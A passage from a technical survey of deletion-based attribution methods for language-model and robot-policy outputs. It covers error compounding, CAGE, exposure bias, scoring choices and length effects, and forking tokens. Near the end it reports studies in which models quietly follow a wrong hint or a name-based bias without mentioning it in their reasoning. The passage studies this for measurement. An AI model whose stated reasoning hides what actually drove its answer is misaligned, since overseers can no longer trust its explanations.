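With $a = 0.9$, the system corrects a tenth of its error at each step. With $a = 1$, errors add up without shrinking or growing. With $a = 1.05$, each error grows by 5% per step.

| Multiplier $a$ | Difference after 10 steps | Difference after 100 steps | Reading at each step if the state is reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
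| 1.05 | 0.13 | 26.1 | 0.01 |

Resetting the state sets $e_{t-1}$ to zero, so $a$ drops out of the equation. Adding up the 100 readings doesn't recover it, because the sum is 1.00 in every row. That total is right for $a = 1$, ten times too high for $a = 0.9$ and 26 times too low for $a = 1.05$. To estimate the multiplier, an experimenter has to let a difference carry over from step to step, for example by deleting the input for one step, restoring it, and tracking the difference afterward. With $a = 0.9$ the difference halves in about seven steps, and with $a = 1.05$ it doubles in about 14.

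Robot policies provide a real example, although the experiment altered internal values instead of deleting an input. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the hidden state at one layer of a policy with a compressed copy at every step. At one layer of OpenVLA, the copy preserved 99.9% of the variance, yet success on simulated tasks fell from 68% to zero. At one layer of another policy, π0.5, the copy preserved only 95.9%, but the robot still succeeded in 97% of its attempts. OpenVLA picks each movement from a fixed set of values, so a small error can shift its choice to a neighbouring value. Jin and colleagues think these shifts compound. Failed runs typically ended with the arm almost still. The camera image then stopped changing, so nothing prompted the policy to move again.

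### When the prefix supplies the deleted content

In text, restoring the original prefix can put back the information that the experimenter deleted. Suppose a prompt contains a report naming the engineer who designed a bridge, and the model's answer mentions her name three times. Deleting the report lowers the probability of her name from 0.95 to 0.01 at the first mention, but only from 0.99 to 0.97 at the second and third, because the model can copy the name from the prefix.

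The log-probability drop is 4.55 nats for the first mention and 0.02 for each later one. Scoring the whole answer detects the effect of deleting the report. But if a developer scores only the last sentence, as ContextCite allows, the drop is 0.02 and the report seems irrelevant. In a free run without the report, the model would write her name at the first mention about once in a hundred runs, and the last sentence would almost never name her. The 0.02 correctly measures the report's direct effect on that sentence, but it doesn't identify where the name came from.

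*Tokengeist* calls this failure "provenance collapse" and gives an example from airline customer support. An agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. This claim depends on the customer's health reason and on an insurance field that the agent looked up much earlier. An attribution method applied once to the whole conversation scores the previous turn highest, although that turn only confirms the cancellation and contains nothing about insurance.

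The proposed remedy is to find the turns that the claim depends on, then the turns that those depend on, and so on back to text from the user or the system's instructions. On one set of agent conversations, this repeated attribution raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over two attention-based methods and four models. Language models produced the reference answers, with some human checking, so the figures measure agreement with those answers rather than with what caused the text.

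### CAGE: passing influence back through the output

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, had already proposed a more mathematical version of this idea, called CAGE. They start from the observation that most attribution methods score the prompt separately for each generated sentence and discard the influence of earlier generated sentences. CAGE keeps that influence and traces it back to the prompt:

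1. For each generated sentence, score every earlier sentence, in the prompt and in the output, with an ordinary attribution method such as the log-probability drop.
2. Set negative scores to zero, then rescale the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence sum to one.
3. Treat the scores as weights on the arrows of a graph, multiply the weights along each path from a prompt sentence to the sentence of interest, and add up the paths.

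If the matrix $A$ holds the weights, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends by itself because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

In the bridge example, suppose the sentence with the first mention gets 90% of its weight from the report and 10% from the user's question. The last sentence gets 80% from that first sentence, 2% directly from the report and 18% from the question. The report's total share in the last sentence is then

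$$0.02 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.74$$

and the question's is 0.26. Without the paths, the shares would be 0.02 and 0.18, and the question would look nine times as important as the report.

Because rescaling makes the weights always sum to one, CAGE measures shares of influence, not amounts. If the model had learned the engineer's name in training, deleting the report might have little effect, but CAGE could still assign the report most of the influence. Influence also can't grow along a path, so CAGE does not distinguish the three cases of the one-line system. When Walker and Ewetz left out the rescaling, values exploded as they passed through the graph. When they also kept negative scores, signs kept flipping, which erased the influence of important sentences. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) sums paths in a similar way for models that process images, with an adjustable weight for longer paths.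 That weight resembles the multiplier $a$, but it is a setting of the method, not a measured property of the model.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods for step 1. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths word problems and checked how evenly each method spread credit over the relevant ones. CAGE improved the result in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. In the other, they deleted prompt sentences in order of importance and tracked the likelihood of the original output, as in a deletion curve. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

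This is good evidence that the intermediate sentences matter for ranking the prompt. But the deletion test measures the likelihood of the original output without generating a new answer, so it doesn't show how well CAGE predicts the changes in a free run.

### Differences that don't matter

Regeneration has the opposite weakness, since harmless changes in wording can count as effects of the deletion. If a deletion makes a model write "let us" instead of "let's", every later word shifts by one position and some of the phrasing may change, but the argument and the answer can stay the same.

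In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured how common harmless differences are, although they compared two models instead of two inputs. They took 7.6 million tokens of text written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and checked which token a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have chosen given the same prefix. The choices differed for 10.8% of the tokens. For each difference, the large model finished the sentence from both tokens, and another language model judged whether the meaning had changed. The meaning changed for 4.9% of all tokens, so more than half of the differences were harmless.

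The remaining differences had large effects. The small model, when it ran freely, reached a different final answer from the large one on 45% of the problems in a mathematics competition. Fu and colleagues then trained a program to identify the consequential tokens and have the large model generate them. Accuracy rose to 4.6 times that of the small model alone, with the large model used for only 12.9% of the tokens. A small share of the tokens evidently accounted for most of the differences that mattered. The judge assessed each difference only to the end of the sentence, so some differences it classed as harmless may have mattered later.

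The objection therefore applies mainly to comparison functions that look at wording. A comparison of final answers would ignore the change to "let us".

### Do models recover from a disturbed prefix?

How fast a difference fades depends on how well the model handles an unusual prefix. Researchers first studied this as exposure bias. Teacher forcing trains a model only on correct prefixes, so one mistake during generation could produce an unfamiliar prefix and lead to more mistakes.

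He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found little sign of this. They trained a small transformer on Wikipedia and had it continue either real text or its own. Continuations of real text scored only about 1% better on standard measures, and the gap didn't widen as the prefix grew from 20 to 60 words. Shuffling the words in a real prefix did more harm, lowering one quality score by 6% to 10%. But the damage shrank as the model wrote more text after the shuffled prefix, an effect He and colleagues called "self-recovery".

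He and colleagues measured the quality of the text, so recovery meant a return to good prose, not necessarily the prose that the model would otherwise have written. After a deletion, a model can self-recover in this sense by writing a fluent story about the wrong person, even if the deletion's effect on the content never fades.

A later study, *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022), found that errors do accumulate. It had GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens, and compared its predictions at each step with those of a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia, used as an approximate ideal. If $\varepsilon$ is the average error per step on real prefixes and $T$ is the number of steps, theory places the total error in a free run between $T\varepsilon$, where errors don't accumulate at all, and $T^2\varepsilon$. The measured total grew almost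 with the square of the length. Free running added 61% to the error when the model always chose the most likely token, and 39% when it sampled.

In the one-line system with $a = 0.9$, adding up $e_t$ over all steps gives 9.1 after 100 steps and 19.1 after 200, so the total about doubles when the length doubles. When $a = 1$, the totals are 50.5 and 201, so it about quadruples. We would therefore expect near-quadratic growth from differences that persist without being amplified. The two studies also measured different things. He and colleagues tested whether the next stretch of text was still good, whereas Arora and colleagues added up the distance from an ideal model's predictions, and text can stay good as that distance accumulates.

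Both studies used models that are very small by current standards, and the debate has continued with larger ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) bases its theory on the assumption that later tokens never undo an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that models recover from many small errors. One piece of evidence is that sampling several answers and taking the most common one improves accuracy. If errors compounded uniformly, the extra samples would mostly add failures.

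*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compared a large model that handles images and text with a smaller one trained to imitate it. The accumulated KL divergence between them was larger on the small model's own prefixes than on reference text, and this difference grew with length. The type of output probably matters too. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable loss of quality when a model continues from its own audio tokens, and a greater loss when the format requires it to predict several tokens at once.

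In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) report the clearest recent experiment on disturbed prefixes. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. To test the effect of earlier mistakes, they wrote wrong answers into the conversation history and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still lowered accuracy even in models with over 200 billion parameters.

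Models that reason at length before answering behaved differently. Qwen3's accuracy in thinking mode stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. If a model ignores its earlier answers, a difference in them can't spread, so $a = 0$. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a simple counter, where the model only adds one at each step, stayed reliable where the running total had failed.

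Even if one mistake doesn't make others more likely, small losses in accuracy per step can add up when a single mistake ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues show that if each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a model has an even chance of completing about $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps. Suppose a deletion lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.98. A step-by-step test shows a loss of one percentage point, but the number of steps the model has an even chance of completing drops from 69 to about 34, and its chance of completing 100 steps falls from 37% to 13%.

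### Small changes over a whole trajectory

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how far small changes can add up in a real agent. It compares a language model before and after reinforcement learning. This changes the model instead of its input, but the calculation is the same as for a deletion because the paper scores recorded runs under both versions with the history held fixed.

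The original and trained models looked similar when compared on single actions in a set of command-line tasks. The original model gave its own actions an average negative log-likelihood of 10.25 and the trained model's actions 12.20. But over a complete successful run by the trained model, the log-likelihood ratio between the two models reached about 228 nats, compared with 26 for the original model's successful runs. At 228 nats, the original model would write that exact sequence of responses about $10^{99}$ times less often than the trained one. The full-run total also includes the written reasoning, so part of the difference from the single-action figures comes from counting more text.

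This calculation fixes the history, so differences do not compound from step to step and the log ratios add. The 228 nats therefore show how large a total small differences can reach through length alone. They do not measure how differently the two versions behave when they run freely.

Zhu and colleagues also tested behaviour, and found that much of the benefit of training was in recovering from errors, which a fixed history can easily hide. In two environments where they could grade single actions, they gave the original and trained models the same intermediate states. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of states in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid game. When they inserted a wrong action just before the state, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained model then completed the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original model.

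The same could happen with a deletion. Suppose an agent's instructions include a sentence on what to do when a command fails. If no command failed in the original run, deleting that sentence may barely change the likelihood of any recorded action. In free runs, the effect of the deletion would show as soon as a command failed.

### Scoring text that the altered model would not write

Teacher-forced scoring can also put the model in situations it would rarely reach by itself. In the bridge example, the probability of 0.97 at the later mentions is measured with the report deleted but the engineer's name already in the answer. Without the report, the model would write that name in about one run in a hundred, so it is debatable whether its behaviour in that situation means anything.

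The drops at each step still sum to the exact change in the log-likelihood of the whole output. Some later drops are also useful by themselves. For example, if a user removes a document halfway through a conversation, the model has to continue from an answer it wrote with the document available. But a later drop isn't evidence of what the model would do if the document had never been there.

The running total of the drops is an easy-to-compute warning sign because it shows how much rarer the prefix has become. After the first mention of the engineer, the total is at least 4.55 nats if no earlier token became more likely, so the altered model would write that prefix at most $1/95$ as often as the original model. Terms after such a jump are computed on a prefix that the altered model would rarely write.

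The experimenter can also reverse the roles by generating an output $y'$ from the altered input and calculating $\log p(y' \mid x') - \log p(y' \mid x)$. Every prefix is then one that the model generated from the altered input. For sentence S in the ten-token example, the average is 0.511 nats, compared with 0.368 in the usual direction. The reversed score requires a new generation for each deletion, and some of its prefixes may be unusual for the original input instead. A large gap between the two directions would at least show that the score depends on the choice of text.

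The altered input can be as unnatural as the prefix. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) removed or replaced the supposedly important words in film reviews and measured how likely the results were under Gemma-2b, a small language model. They counted a text as out of distribution, meaning unlike the text the model normally handles, if its likelihood was lower than that of 99% of the original sentences. Each range below shows how the share of altered texts that were out of distribution varied across three methods of choosing the important words and, in the last row, also across three models that rewrote the reviews.

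| Change to the input | Instruction-tuned model | Model fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the words | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Replacing them with a mask symbol | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Blocking attention to them | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Rewriting them with another language model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

For the general-purpose model, then, a drop in likelihood after masking may reflect the strangeness of the input as much as the loss of information. Rewriting the input mostly avoids this problem. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's method, an editor model fills the gaps with fluent text meant to change the classifier's answer, and an attribution method scores better if the editor can do this by changing fewer words. The rankings of attribution methods agreed across different editors but varied considerably between the cruder replacements.

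But rewriting measures the effect of the added words as well as the loss of the original ones. If an editor changes "a moving film" to "a tedious film", the input loses "moving" and gains "tedious", which is evidence for the opposite answer. Deleting whole sentences and repairing any broken references is probably a better way to measure the effect of missing information. The form of the deletion still matters. In their tests of CAGE, Walker and Ewetz replaced each deleted sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, which would rarely occur in the middle of an ordinary prompt.

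## Outputs that differ in length

A deletion often changes how much a model writes as well as what it writes. The teacher-forced score avoids alignment problems because it evaluates the original output under both inputs, so each token is compared with itself. The result is a list of token-level drops, which the experimenter still has to combine into one number. The usual choices are to add them, average them, or keep only those in a chosen span, such as the sentence that states the answer.

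### Sum, average or span

Suppose the output in the ten-token example continues with 90 more tokens, perhaps a standard safety notice, that neither deletion affects.

| Score (nats) | S, 10 tokens | S, 100 tokens | R, 10 tokens | R, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.588 | 0.588 | 2.262 | 2.262 |
| Average per token | 0.059 | 0.006 | 0.226 | 0.023 |
| Span: the token "left" only | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0 | 0 |

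The notice doesn't change the sums but divides the averages by ten. An average drop of 0.006 nats looks negligible, even though the model still goes right in half its runs without S.

Summing and averaging token log-probabilities rank deletions on the same output identically, because the average divides every sum by the same number of tokens. Captum sums them and *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* averages them, but this doesn't affect the ranking. The sum is the better number to report because a drop in it corresponds to a probability ratio. A drop of 0.588 nats makes the original text 1.8 times less likely, however much unaffected text follows.

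Scoring only the span "left" reverses the ranking of S and R, so it agrees with the free-running score for the route. This works well here because the route is the first token, so no earlier output can carry the deleted information, unlike in the bridge example, where the engineer's name did.

Many published scores combine these choices. To evaluate ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues split each response into sentences, added up the drops within each sentence, and averaged these sums over sentences. *Tracing the Evidence* uses the sum to divide credit between an image and its text prompt, but its deletion curves plot the exponential of the average log-probability over the whole response, including the reasoning. Such a curve can hide a large effect on a short answer. If a deletion makes a five-token answer 100 times less likely and leaves the probabilities of the other 495 tokens unchanged,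 the plotted value falls by less than 1%.

### Comparing drops between outputs

When the outputs differ, the sum depends on both the strength of an effect and the amount of text. If R affected 90 wording tokens instead of nine, the sum would rise from 2.3 to 22.6 nats, even though each token would depend on R as much as before. The average is usually better here if the outputs contain similar amounts of unaffected text.

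Papers don't always make clear whether they report a sum or an average over tokens. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use ContextCite's name "top-k log-probability drop" for an average over tokens. On HotpotQA, removing the top sentence their method found gave a drop of 0.521. For a 20-token answer, an average drop of that size means that the whole answer became more than 30,000 times less likely, whereas a total drop of 0.521 would make it only 1.7 times less likely.

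Averaging log-probability over tokens doesn't remove every effect of length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how certain Llama 3.1 8B was of its own translations, summaries and solutions to maths problems. The model appeared less certain of longer outputs when measured by total log-probability, but more certain of them by per-token measures. The per-token trend is probably because models become more confident as a text goes on. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that average log-probability rose steadily from the beginning of a response to its end.

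These results are about likelihoods under one input, whereas a drop is the difference between likelihoods under two inputs, so any trend they share cancels out. But drops may also shrink toward the end of an output, because the prefix contains more and more of the deleted content. A long answer could then have a lower average drop than a short one even if both depended entirely on the same document.

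Vashurin and colleagues correct their scores for length by fitting a straight line to score against length and keeping each score's difference from the line. For summaries and maths, where quality also varies with length, they add that part of the trend back. The same correction could work for drops, though part of the trend may again be real, because long answers may depend on more of the input. Another option is to divide each drop by the drop from deleting the entire input, as Gong and colleagues did with blank images.

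### The end-of-sequence token

The probability of a complete output has one more factor than the product over its visible tokens, for the end-of-sequence token that finishes it. In the standard formula, from *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026), this factor comes first:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{end} \mid x, y) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the likelihood of $y$ leaves out the end-of-sequence token, it is only the probability that an output begins with $y$, which *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) calls the prefix probability.

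The difference between the two methods matters most when a deletion changes the length of the output. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and adds "answer in one word". The original output is "Paris", and the experimenter deletes the added instruction.

| | With the instruction | Without it | Drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Probability of stopping after "Paris" | 0.97 | 0.05 | 2.97 |
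| Probability of the complete output | 0.951 | 0.048 | 3.00 |

The model answers with "Paris" alone in 95% of runs with the instruction and in fewer than 5% without it, when it usually goes on to write a full sentence. Scoring only the visible word makes the instruction appear to have no effect.

The end token is easy to leave out by mistake, because software often strips special tokens when it converts an output to text. A program that rescores the saved text has to restore the end token that the model uses to finish a reply. If the output was cut off by a length limit, however, the model generated no end token, so the right quantity is the prefix probability without one.

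If the original output ends in punctuation, the drop in likelihood can occur there instead of at the end token. For the output "Paris.", most of the drop would occur at the full stop, because after the deletion the model would continue with a word such as "is". Once the full stop is in the prefix, the end token may be likely under both inputs. In *SPES*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) found that their speech models always predicted the end token from the strong punctuation mark before it, regardless of the audio.

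### Regenerated texts of unequal length

Regeneration gives two texts to compare, and comparing them by position fails if one has an extra word. Most text measures avoid this problem, but length affects them in different ways.

For example, suppose the original output is "Turn left at the mill and cross the old bridge", which has ten words. After three different deletions, the model writes:

- **Shorter:** "Turn left at the mill"
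- **Longer:** the original sentence, followed by "It takes ten minutes, so you should arrive before noon"
- **Wrong way:** the original sentence with "right" in place of "left"

| | Shorter | Longer | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Word error rate | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Match error rate | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| BLEU (1 is identical) | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| New text implies the original | No | Yes | No |
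| Original implies the new text | Yes | No | No |

By the three word-based measures, sending the traveller the wrong way is the smallest change.

Word error rate, a measure from speech recognition, is the smallest number of words that must be substituted, removed or added to turn the reference into the other text, divided by the number of words in the reference. Here the reference is the original output. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) notes that the rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Missing words alone can't raise it above 100%, but extra words can raise it without limit. The rate also depends on which text is the reference. If the new output adds ten words to a ten-word original, the rate is 100%, but if the 20-word text were the original and the ten-word text the new output, it would be 50%.

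This lets one long output dominate an average. If nine outputs have a rate of 5% and the tenth has a rate of 500%, the average is 54.5%. Fucci and colleagues cap the rate at 100% for this reason. Match error rate avoids the problem by including extra words in the denominator, which keeps it at or below 100% and gives the same value whichever output is treated as the reference. But a bounded measure loses some information about the errors. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) compares two systems that get every word wrong, one of which also produces so many extra words that its word error rate is 200%. Both have a match error rate of 100%. Scoring them equally is reasonable if the question is whether any of the original information survived, but not if the amount of extra text matters.

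BLEU treats short and long texts by separate rules. It was designed for translation, and Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, define it as the geometric mean of the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the new text that also occur in the reference, multiplied by a brevity penalty. If the new text has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, the penalty is

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

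Every word sequence in the shorter text matches the original, so its score of 0.37 comes entirely from the length penalty, $e^{1-10/5}$. The longer text gets no penalty, but its extra words lower the shares of matching sequences of one to four words to 10/20, 9/19, 8/18 and 7/17.

Papineni and colleagues calculate the brevity penalty over a whole collection of texts, because calculating it sentence by sentence would penalize short sentences harshly. A deletion experiment that applies BLEU to single outputs penalizes short outputs in this way. Suppose the original output has 10 words and two rollouts have 5 and 15. The penalty for the two together is 1, which leaves the score unchanged, while the average of their separate penalties is 0.68.

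Length can affect embedding similarity even though the measure has no explicit length term. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* reports that, with embeddings from the DeBERTa model, random pairs of online comments had an average similarity of 0.879 when both had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120. A similarity of 0.95 would therefore be well above the random-pair average for two short outputs but below it for two long ones.

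That 2026 paper also cut the same 20,000 comments to lengths from 10 to 150 words. Its measure of their similarity rose with length for another embedding model too, from 0.452 to 0.612.

The evidence that length affects similarity scores is mixed. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no strong link between length and similarity when it compared paragraphs with their paraphrases. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) suggests that some apparent length effects come from changes of topic within a text and from the way embedding models merge many word vectors into one. Length may therefore matter less when a deletion leaves the meaning intact than when it produces an unrelated text. As a precaution, one can measure the similarity of unrelated outputs of the same lengths to see what score to expect by chance.

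Whether an entailment test passes depends more on its direction than on the lengths of the outputs. The longer text implies the original despite its extra content, but the shorter text doesn't because it leaves out the bridge. In the other direction, the original implies the shorter text but not the longer one. Testing both directions detects additions as well as omissions, but it also counts a harmless extra remark as a change.

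In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) checked seven measures of correctness against human judgments of 450 answers to questions. AlignScore, which uses a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, separated right from wrong answers regardless of length. ROUGE-L F1, a word-overlap measure, favoured short answers. The best cut-off for embedding similarity depended on how wordy the answers were. The recall version of ROUGE-L ignores extra words, but a model can therefore score well by listing several wrong answers along with the right one.

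If a deletion might affect output length, reporting the average number of output tokens before and after it as a separate score makes the other measures easier to interpret.

### Movements that take different amounts of time

Robot movements raise the same problem, with time in place of word position. In *IMPACT-VLA*, for example, Kim and Park (2026) compare positions at equal times, hold the last position if the altered run finishes early, and cut off anything after the original run's end. Each of these conventions can make a delay alone count as a deviation.

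Suppose a robot arm moves 60 cm in a straight line at 10 cm per second, so the original run takes six seconds. After a deletion, the arm waits one second and then makes the same movement.

- **Comparing at equal times:** The delayed arm is 10 cm behind from the end of the first second onward. The average distance over six seconds is 9.2 cm, although both arms follow the same path.
- **Cutting off the excess:** The comparison ends at six seconds, with the delayed arm still 10 cm from its target. The final second, in which it arrives, doesn't count.
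- **Holding the last position:** This applies if the original run is the one with the pause. The altered run then finishes a second early, and the comparison measures its resting position against an arm that is still moving. The average distance over seven seconds is 8.6 cm.

Cutting off the excess can also hide a real difference, for example if the delayed arm knocked over a cup after six and a half seconds.

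Time warping removes the delay by matching points along the two paths in order, regardless of when the arm reached them, much as word error rate lines up words. In this example it gives a distance of zero, which is misleading if timing matters, as when the arm has to pick an object off a moving belt.

Scoring by task outcome avoids the alignment problem because it doesn't require matching points between the two runs. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf and the time limit is long enough, both runs succeed, so the deletion has no effect on success. With a limit of six and a half seconds, the delayed run would count as a failure. Kim and Park's simulated tasks have limits of 220 to 300 steps, so a long enough delay would also count as a failure there. Similarly, a text generator that reasons for longer after a deletion may reach its token limit before it gives a correct answer. Recording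 the completion time and whether each failed run hit the limit separates slow runs from wrong ones.

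## Effects that appear only later in the sequence or in the final result

Deleting part of an input can leave the next few outputs almost unchanged and still change how the run ends. The delay can arise in three ways:

- The deletion changes one early choice that settles everything after it. For example, a model that no longer has today's date may assume the wrong year and then reason correctly to a wrong answer.
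- The deletion shifts many steps slightly in the same direction, and the shifts add up.
- The deletion changes an action, and the environment responds differently. A robot that reaches two centimetres too far knocks over a cup, and its next camera image shows the cup lying on its side.

The log-probability drop captures early choices and small shifts because both change the likelihood of the original text, but it doesn't measure their effect on the final result. Effects that pass through an environment are harder to measure because one recorded run contains only the environment's responses to the original actions. A score computed from that run alone can't include how the environment would respond to a new action.

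### One early choice

The text a language model writes before its final answer usually determines that answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the British head of state. If it first writes "The current year is 2021", it will almost certainly answer Queen Elizabeth, but if it writes 2024, it will answer King Charles. The paper calls a token like the year a forking token.

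To find such tokens in text written by GPT-3.5, now a very old model, they used the following procedure:

1. Generate one answer and record the likely alternatives to each of its tokens.
2. Put each alternative in place of the original token and let the model finish the text many times.
3. Extract the final answer from every completion, and estimate the probability of each answer at each position.
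4. Test statistically for positions where these probabilities jump.

In one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely until token 34, when the probability suddenly concentrated on a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

Forking tokens make it possible to combine teacher forcing with regeneration. Suppose a deletion affects only the token at position $t$, and let $q(w)$ be the chance of some outcome $A$ after the model writes token $w$ there. The deletion's effect on the outcome is then

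$$P(A \mid x) - P(A \mid x') = \sum_w \big[p(w \mid x, y_{<t}) - p(w \mid x', y_{<t})\big]\, q(w)$$

For example, suppose deleting the date from a prompt lowers the probability of "2024" from 0.98 to 0.4, and the model answers King Charles 99% of the time after "2024" and 5% of the time after any other year. The chance of that answer falls by $0.58 \times 0.94$, or 55 percentage points. The log-probability of the original output falls by 0.90 nats, all at the year token. It would fall by the same amount if the token were a word with a harmless synonym and the same two probabilities, but then $q$, the probability of the final answer, would be the same after either word, and the deletion wouldn't change the outcome.

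Teacher forcing gives the differences in brackets, and rollouts give $q$. An experimenter can generate all the rollouts from the original input and reuse them for every deletion that acts only through the same token. Reusing them could save a lot of computation when testing many sentences, but it would miss any effect a deletion has after the fork.

One way to look for forks with less compute is to pick the positions where the model is most uncertain. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that the alternatives at these positions often mean nearly the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". Rollouts avoid this mistake because they measure what each alternative leads to.

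A seemingly trivial token can also determine the final answer. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) compares Llama-3.2-3B with a version altered to favour common words less. In one maths problem, the ordinary model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. The altered model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the right answer. The paper presents this and two similar cases only as illustrations.

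### Many small shifts

An outcome can also change substantially even when no single token is decisive. Suppose a model writes 41 sentences of reasoning, each leaning towards answer A or answer B, and then gives the answer that most of them lean towards. Each sentence leans towards B with probability 0.6 if the prompt contains a hint for B, and 0.5 if it doesn't. Deleting the hint lowers the chance of answering B from about 90% to 50%.

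In the ten-token example, deleting sentence S had the same effect on the route, but the whole drop of 0.588 nats fell on one token. Here, no sentence contributes more than $\ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$ nats, and sentences that lean towards A contribute −0.22 nats. An experimenter who looked for a large drop at one step would not find one.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied real hints of this kind. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each selected a reasoning text that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

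Macar and colleagues then copied this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. They kept only the first sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. The share of runs that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they kept more sentences, with no spike at any one sentence. They describe the hint's influence as subtle, diffuse and cumulative, and call the result "nudged reasoning".

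This procedure lies between the two scores, since the early sentences come from the original output and the model generates the rest freely. Transplanting no sentences gives an ordinary free run without the hint, while transplanting all of them fixes the reasoning, so the hint's absence can affect only the final answer.

Write $h_i$ for the chance that the model gives the hinted answer when it continues without the hint from the first $i$ sentences, and let the last sentence, number $N$, state the answer. The hint's total effect is then the sum of the average changes from one sentence to the next:

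$$P(\text{B} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{B} \mid \text{no hint}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb E_{\text{hint}}\big[h_i - h_{i-1}\big]$$

where the average covers all reasoning texts that the model writes with the hint. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the final $h_N$, equal to 1 for texts that answer B and 0 for the rest, minus the starting value $h_0$. If the model had written the sentences without the hint, every term would average zero. Any average rise therefore comes from the hint.

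The published curves don't have this property, because Macar and colleagues chose only texts that ended in the hinted answer. The curve for such a text has to end high even if no hint was involved, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the hint had an effect. Running the same procedure on unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the gradual pattern is due to the hint. Macar and colleagues have more direct evidence that the hint changes the reasoning itself. For example, the word "Wait", which these models often use when they begin to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when the prompt included the hint.

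In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. Only the name on the résumé changed, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Across eight résumés, which kinds of sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. This figure comes from a regression, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The result still suggests that changing the name while holding the reasoning fixed would miss most of the bias.

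### When the model writes the deleted content again

Regeneration can also understate the importance of an idea, because a model may simply restore what the experimenter removed. Macar and colleagues measured this with a "resilience" score for sentences in a model's reasoning:

1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence whose embedding is most similar to that of the removed one.
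3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the content has come back. Add one to the count, cut again at the new sentence and repeat.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough.

The count is the number of times the content reappeared after being removed. The importance measure compares outcomes with the sentence in place to outcomes from runs in which nothing similar ever reappeared. The simpler measure from the earlier *Thought Anchors* requires only that the replacement at that position differ from the original.

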